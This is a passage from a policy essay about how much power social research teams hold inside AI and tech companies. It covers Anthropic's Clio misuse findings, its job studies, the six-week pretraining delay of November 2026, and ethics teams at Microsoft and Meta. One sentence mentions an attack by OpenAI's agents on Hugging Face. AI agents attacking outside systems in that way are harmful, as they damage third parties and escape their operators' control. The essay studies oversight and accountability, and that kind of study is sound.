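Clio led to specific decisions at Anthropic. It found many accounts used to ask Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but the accounts belonged to a network producing spam, so Anthropic removed them. Anthropic also removed people who were reselling access to Claude and a group that used identical instructions to generate sexual role-play.

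The research also exposed faults in the filters that look for harmful conversations. The filters wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs and the statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters, but often missed translations of sexually explicit text. Anthropic published these failures. According to Field, the company then stepped up its detection of coordinated misuse and made Clio an important part of its safety monitoring.

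This case meets the four tests for influence fairly well. Anthropic made specific decisions, its existing filters had missed the spam network, and we know how the findings reached the staff who could act. But Anthropic already wanted to stop spammers from exploiting its free service. The research helped it do that, much as auction theorists helped the FCC after Congress had decided to sell licences.

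Before the 2024 American elections, the Societal Impacts team also did work closer to political science, analysing how people might misuse Claude for politics. The safety team used the results to decide what to work on first, though the company's rules already banned campaigning and election interference.

In an earlier project, in 2023, Anthropic and a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, asked about 1,000 randomly chosen Americans to propose and discuss rules for a chatbot. Anthropic compared the results with its own constitution, the written principles it uses to train Claude, and made some changes. This is probably the best example of social research affecting Claude itself, but Field does not say what the changes were, so it is hard to judge how much they mattered.

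Anthropic has changed its public description of the Societal Impacts team since Field's visit. In mid-2026 it described a technical team that explored how people use AI. It now says the team's findings lead to changes in Claude's behaviour, new tests and better products (Anthropic), which is what members had told Field they wanted. The description gives no example, so it is better evidence of what the team is now supposed to do than of what it has done.

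### Anthropic's own junior jobs

Anthropic's economists have also studied the company. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that the company was hiring a smaller share of junior technical staff as AI agents took on more work. By August the agents that employees directed were working six hours for every hour an employee worked.

The junior share of Anthropic's technical hires fell from 27 per cent in early 2025 to 9 per cent in 2026, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. The number of junior hires may have fallen much less, because the company tripled in size in a year. If it had hired 100 technical staff in the first period and 300 in the second, it would have hired 27 juniors each time. But about a third of managers in machine learning said in April that they had hired fewer people because of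 AI.

Anthropic has begun to set up an early-warning system and a scheme for moving staff between jobs. If the economists' findings prompted these measures, they would be the clearest case of labour research changing company policy. But the company was growing fast and had good reason to keep experienced staff, so it might have introduced the measures anyway. Moving existing employees doesn't help graduates who never get hired, and the economists accept in their study that one company's measures cannot solve that problem.

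For Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), the economists interviewed people at 58 companies that use Claude. The interviewees described a similar pattern of few layoffs but less hiring. There is no sign that Anthropic has limited what it sells to these companies as a result.

### Governments and the data

Australia has made the most explicit commitment to use the Economic Index. In a memorandum signed on 1 April 2026, the Australian Government (2026) and Anthropic agreed to use it to study AI's effects, particularly in natural resources, agriculture, healthcare and financial services. The index may be least useful for natural resources and agriculture, because people in physical jobs use Claude relatively little.

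The memorandum has no legal force, and data was not the government's main reason for signing it. The Australian Government's *Meeting with Mr Dario Amodei* (2026), a briefing for ministers, lists the government's first aim as encouraging Anthropic to invest in Australia. Australia had already announced in December 2025 that it would seek agreements with leading AI companies. The briefing also includes Amodei's warning that AI might displace up to half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. But so far no Australian tax, benefit or training programme appears to have changed because of the index.

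In the United States, Anthropic's data has reached lawmakers less directly. *Anthropic Economic Index*, a set of online notes, points out that the Stanford study of young workers used the index to separate jobs in which AI mostly automates tasks from those in which it mostly assists people. The study later reached the Senate, though it has not led to a law.

### The training delay of November 2026

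On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and longest stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. If economic or social research had helped cause the delay, that would be strong evidence that such research can affect a company's most important decisions.

Amodei gave other reasons for the delay. In the announcement, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he said it was "primarily" to improve the security of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and its alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend). He said no incident had prompted it. According to ABC News, he also said Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its safety progress by January.

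The word "primarily" leaves room for other motives, but his earlier writing gives little reason to think that jobs were among them. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) named "serious economic disruption" as one of AI's risks and linked to the Institute's economic scenarios. He also wrote that a slower pace would give society more time to debate how to use AI. But he said that AI's growing ability to build better AI and the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face were what convinced him to slow down.

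For the first of these, he linked to a paper from the Institute, so its work may have played some part, but that paper was about AI improving itself, not about wages or elections. The five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) are similar: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on self-improvement, and a slower pace overall. None of them directly concerns work. Six weeks would also do little about unemployment, since hardly anyone could retrain in that time.

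Some people doubt that the delay hurt Anthropic much. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had finished one round of pretraining and was presenting a normal gap as a sacrifice. Another replied that staff would probably expose such a trick. Amodei considers six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The shares rose by 15.9 per cent that day, so investors were evidently not alarmed.

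Others accept that the measures are real but think they are too small. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on improving AI. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly inadequate. After an earlier slowdown at Anthropic, former OpenAI employee Steven Adler had told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed predictable limits that outsiders could verify, instead of one-off decisions by companies.

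### Influence or reputation?

Anthropic argues that publishing research changes other companies as well as Anthropic itself. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". When people accept a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. On this view, a good reputation is useful because it makes competitors behave better.

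Critics think the research mainly benefits Anthropic's reputation. Field suggests that the Societal Impacts team may have done more than any other to make Anthropic look like the safe AI company. Decoder with Nilay Patel's *The tiny team trying to keep AI from destroying everything* (2025) says that this image is sincere and helps win business and government customers, but that the team struggles to influence products. Research can also support expansion more directly. Anthropic's *How Australia Uses Claude* (2026), published to mark the company's new Sydney office and its agreement with the government, reported that Australians used Claude more than four times as much as their population would predict.

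Even a worrying result can help to sell Claude. Anthropic's study of its own workforce reports that staff produced more code, closed more sales and processed more contracts as they adopted AI. That may alarm graduates looking for work, but it may also persuade employers to buy. The list of failures in Anthropic's safety filters is better evidence that the team can publish what it likes, because it made the product look worse.

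Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts the company, and sometimes does not. He objects to the race to the top because it also encourages companies to race towards more powerful AI, and because he considers even Anthropic's standards far too low.

The two cases are compatible, since a company can value research for its publicity and still act on some of it. Anthropic has acted most readily when the findings helped it enforce its own rules. Competitors have been slower to follow its example than one would expect from Amodei's argument. Four years after Ganguli began building the team, Field found no direct equivalent at OpenAI, Meta or Anthropic's other big rivals, though OpenAI's economists studied some of the same questions.

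## What gives a research team power inside a company?

AI companies have few rules that research on jobs or loneliness could help enforce, so the effect of such research depends on how much power the researchers have. Suppose an economist at an AI company finds that a new product will put many clerks out of work, and wants the company to release it more slowly. The table lists five things that would help the economist, and what is publicly known about whether societal research teams at OpenAI and Anthropic have had them.

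| Source of power | How it could change the release | Have societal teams had it? |
|---|---|---|
| Required sign-off | The company cannot launch the product until the economist agrees | No known case |
| Control over staff or computing | The economist can assign people to fix the problem, or withhold resources the product needs | Very little beyond their own small teams |
| Direct line to the board | The objection reaches people who can overrule the product's managers | Sometimes: Miles Brundage advised OpenAI's board |
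| Freedom to publish | Executives change the product to avoid an embarrassing paper | Partly: both companies review what staff publish |
| Threat of outside enforcement | Ignoring the finding could lead to a fine or a lawsuit | Rarely, for research on work or politics |

Someone with none of these has to rely on persuasion.

### What ethics staff say about their work

Technology companies hired people to raise this kind of concern long before ChatGPT, usually under the name of ethics. *Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019) draws on interviews with 17 people, most of them responsible for ethics at large companies with offices in California. Nearly all said outside pressure was a main reason their jobs existed. One said ethics never makes a company money but can save it a lot. Another, a senior research manager, said that if a review slowed staff down without adding value, "people literally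 won't do it, because they don't have to".

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people, mainly current or former ethics staff at technology companies. Product teams were usually friendly, but product managers controlled the time and money and resisted anything that might delay a launch. Companies also judged staff by measures such as revenue and monthly users. An intern at a company that depended on keeping users engaged had to find proof that ignoring a harm would lose the company more money than slowing users down. He never saw proof that strong. The company also reorganised so often that he had three bosses in three months. Each reorganisation could break up the relationships that ethics staff relied on.

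Persuasion sometimes worked, especially when staff joined a project before engineers had trained a model. One woman avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help teams make a better product. This tactic is sensible, but it works only when the harm also makes the product worse, so it may not help with an AI agent that does clerks' work well enough to replace them.

Both samples are small. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. Those who agreed may have been unusually frustrated. Metcalf and colleagues also note that companies rarely talk about products they decided not to launch, so some successes may be hidden from outsiders. But the two studies describe much the same obstacles, and Ali and colleagues cite a survey in which 80 per cent of algorithm auditors said that clients had not carried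 out some of their recommendations.

### Microsoft's ethics and society team

In 2020 Microsoft had a team of about 30 engineers, designers and philosophers who helped product staff apply the company's AI principles. In October 2022 it moved most of them elsewhere, leaving about seven on the team. John Montgomery, a vice president, told the team that Microsoft's chief executive and chief technology officer were pressing very hard to get OpenAI's latest models to customers. An employee asked him to reconsider, and he refused. Microsoft closed the team the following March, according to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*.

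In 2022 the team warned that Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures from written descriptions, could copy an artist's style almost perfectly if a user typed the artist's name. It also warned that complaints from artists could damage Microsoft's brand. It suggested blocking the names of living artists and setting up a marketplace for their work. Employees say Microsoft did neither and launched the tool in several countries. Microsoft says it modified the tool before launch to address the team's concerns.

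If Microsoft is right, the memo had some influence, but it is hard to say how much without knowing what the company changed. The team had the expertise and a way to reach the product's managers, but it couldn't stop the launch. Microsoft was also under heavy commercial pressure. It told investors that each percentage point of the search market it took from Google would bring in $2 billion in revenue.

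Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes rules for the whole company, and said it had put more people responsible for its AI principles into product teams. One former employee said product staff often didn't know how to apply the Office's principles, and that the ethics team had shown them how.

### Meta's study of the 2020 election

A company can make its research more credible by sharing control with outsiders. In 2020 Facebook, now Meta, invited academics, many of them political scientists, to study how its platforms affected that year's American election. Facebook (2020) promised that the researchers would register their plans in advance, ask users for consent and publish in journals that anyone could read. It also invited Michael Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, to observe the project.

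In the main experiments, the researchers changed what some volunteers saw for up to three months. Some saw posts in chronological order instead of the order set by Meta's algorithm, some stopped seeing posts that others had reshared, and some left the platform for a while. The researchers surveyed the volunteers repeatedly and compared them with users whose feeds had not changed.

Wagner spent more than 500 hours in meetings and held 41 interviews with Meta's researchers and members of the academic team. In *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, he told Hendrix (2023) how control was divided. The table summarises his account.

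| | Who controlled it |
|---|---|
| Money | Meta paid for the study, but the academics took no pay from it |
| Questions and design | The academics, though Meta could refuse on privacy or legal grounds and would not let them test new features |
| Users' raw data | Meta; the academics could check the code but not hold the data |
| Interpretation | The academics |
| Order of the papers | Both, with Meta guiding the choice |

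The first four papers, published in July 2023, found that the changes affected what people saw but did not reduce political polarisation. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) said the academics had "full operational and intellectual independence". Wagner agreed that the work was rigorous and trustworthy, but called the arrangement "independence by permission" and did not think other companies should copy it.

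In one of Wagner's examples, a team of academics asked Meta for data on who follows whom, and Meta refused. After a journal had accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that the team could have used network data after all, and that another team was using a different kind. This may have been a misunderstanding. But former employees told Wagner that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully and were unlikely to volunteer anything more. Outsiders can't ask precise questions about a company's data if they don't know what it stores.

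Meta's researchers had also suggested finishing the experiments first, and told Wagner that those papers were the least likely to find large effects. There was an innocent reason for this order, since experiments are quicker to analyse. Still, the first headlines suggested that Facebook was not to blame for polarisation. Nick Clegg, a senior Meta executive, said the papers added to research showing little evidence that Meta's platforms alone caused harmful polarisation. Wagner thought this claim went beyond what the studies showed.

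A more serious problem emerged later. *Addressing social media platforms' influence on academic research* (Heiss and Freiling, 2026) reports that Facebook made significant changes to its algorithm during the study, which may have reduced polarising content. Suppose that unreliable posts filled 10 per cent of a feed under the usual algorithm, 6 per cent under the altered one, and 8 per cent of a chronological feed. The experiment would show the algorithm doing better than the chronological feed, although it normally did worse. Even though the academics controlled the analysis, Meta could affect the results by changing the algorithm they used as a baseline.

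The study also had little chance to influence Meta's decisions. The agreement kept results from Meta's executives until a few weeks before publication to protect the academics' independence. That was nearly three years after the election, and Wagner doubted that the findings would lead to major changes before the next one. A research team inside the company could have warned executives much sooner, but the public would have had less reason to believe its findings.

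### Guaranteed publication rights

A right to publish would make it harder for companies to bury findings they dislike. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) says that scientists at technology companies generally sign extensive confidentiality agreements and need approval before they publish. Publishing can also be risky for the researcher. Platformer reported that Google fired Timnit Gebru, who studied the ethics of AI, after a dispute over a paper that criticised large language models.

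Companies object that papers could expose users' data or help competitors. Meta's agreement with the academics offers a compromise. The company could object on privacy or legal grounds, but the academics had the final say over their conclusions. The first results suited Meta, so they were not a hard test of its promise. By December 2024, six of the 17 planned papers had appeared, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*.

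A company can also shape research by choosing whom to fund and what data to share, even if it never blocks a paper. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers on social media in leading journals. In 49 per cent, at least one author had recently worked for, collaborated with or taken money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, but such a tie was visible to readers in only 20 per cent. Papers with ties were more common in research on why users share misinformation and less common in research on how platforms work. This doesn't prove that the companies steered anyone, since researchers who already preferred to study users may have sought the companies out. Papers with ties also got about twice as much attention as those without, including in policy documents.

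### A legal right to company data

Researchers who depend on a company's goodwill can lose access to its data at any time. X, formerly Twitter, ended free access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a popular tool for tracking posts, in 2024. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) describes the consequences. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines to give researchers access if they reach at least a tenth of the EU's population, about 45 million people, each month.

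The Act covers public data, such as posts, and data that only the company can see. A researcher has to go through several steps to get the company's internal data.

1. The researcher, who must belong to an academic institution and have no commercial interest, applies to study a "systemic risk", such as harm to elections or to users' mental health. The application must explain how the researcher will protect the data, which must not be available any other way.
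2. A national regulator checks the application, often over several rounds.
3. The regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base makes the decision. For most large platforms this is Ireland.
4. If the regulator approves, the company has to provide the data.

Regulators had not approved any of these applications by mid-September 2026, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), notes on a lecture by the researcher Katrin Weller. Platforms had argued that the data was too sensitive and that academics might handle it carelessly, but Weller noted that the same companies regularly sell such data to customers. Access to public data has worked better, but Heiss and Freiling report that many platforms have read the rules narrowly and delayed or rejected applications without a clear reason.

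The Digital Services Act does at least let regulators fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026). In July 2026 the European Commission accepted X's plan to give researchers better access (Executive Digest, *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE*, 2026). X had withdrawn free access three years earlier, so this is some evidence that enforcement can get a reluctant company to change course, though X has until January 2027 to carry out the plan.

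In August the Commission added ChatGPT to the list, as a search engine. Academics may therefore be able to ask OpenAI for data on whether ChatGPT affects elections or makes people lonelier. Economists may find it harder to request data, because job losses are not among the risks Peers lists.

The law could also strengthen researchers inside these companies. It requires large platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks and to submit to independent audits. An employee who finds that a feature harms teenagers can therefore tell a product manager that the company has a legal duty to act. The ethics staff in Metcalf and colleagues' study lacked that argument. Weller thought it was still somewhat unclear whether the rules had improved anything for users.

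### Protection for whistleblowers

Researchers who find something alarming may have to choose between keeping quiet and risking their careers. One man who had started the AI ethics work at a company told Ali and colleagues that he left because he expected to have to blow the whistle one day and had no protection. Wagner wants laws that let researchers at social media companies share more data and speak more openly about how the companies work. He expects companies to resist such laws because they would make more bad news public.

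Leaks have informed the public. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, revealed the company's research on how Instagram harmed teenagers' mental health. Four other Meta employees later gave Congress documents that they said showed the company hiding research on risks to children. In August 2026 Meta agreed, subject to court approval, to default time limits and other protections for American teenagers as part of a settlement worth billions of dollars. The leaks may have helped bring this about, but their effect is hard to separate from that of the lawsuits.

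Stronger whistleblower protection could also make companies do less research, because a company that expects leaks may decide it is safer not to investigate. The four employees alleged that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers not to collect some sensitive data, including data on children who used its virtual reality headsets, to avoid trouble with regulators. Meta said that any deletions of data were to protect children's privacy. Whistleblower laws therefore work best alongside a duty to investigate, like the one in the Digital Services Act.

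Existing whistleblower protections may not cover social research. California's SB 53 protects employees who deal with the most serious risks from frontier AI, so an economist who revealed a hidden forecast of job losses would probably have to rely on other laws.

### Authority from the board

The ethics staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed wanted company leaders to require early reviews and let the staff insist on changes before a launch. A board could give a societal research team that power and stop executives from closing the team without the board's consent. This would most directly address the weakness that Microsoft's team had.

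Managers object that reviews take time and that a small team cannot check everything. One director told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team because each product group had its own standards. Those standards were evidently not enough, since academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms. But he was right that a few people could not examine every product, so a board would have to choose which ones to review.

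Hardly any company seems to have tried this for social research, so there is little evidence on whether it works. Brundage could speak to OpenAI's board, but he could not require it to do anything. Directors also have a duty to shareholders, and may be reluctant to let economists delay a profitable product that breaks no law.

A board would also need to say what should trigger a review. When ethics staff asked engineers to check how fairly a model treated different groups, the engineers asked what score they had to reach, and often there was no answer. Setting a threshold for job losses is even harder, since nobody has agreed how many are too many or whether a company should decide. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, an essay from May 2026, argues that AI companies lack the legitimacy to design society's response to unemployment. It proposes that they provide usage data, measures of job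 displacement and automatic triggers, and leave the bargaining to the people affected. A board could adopt part of this now by requiring executives to publish those measures and to explain themselves when one passes a set level.
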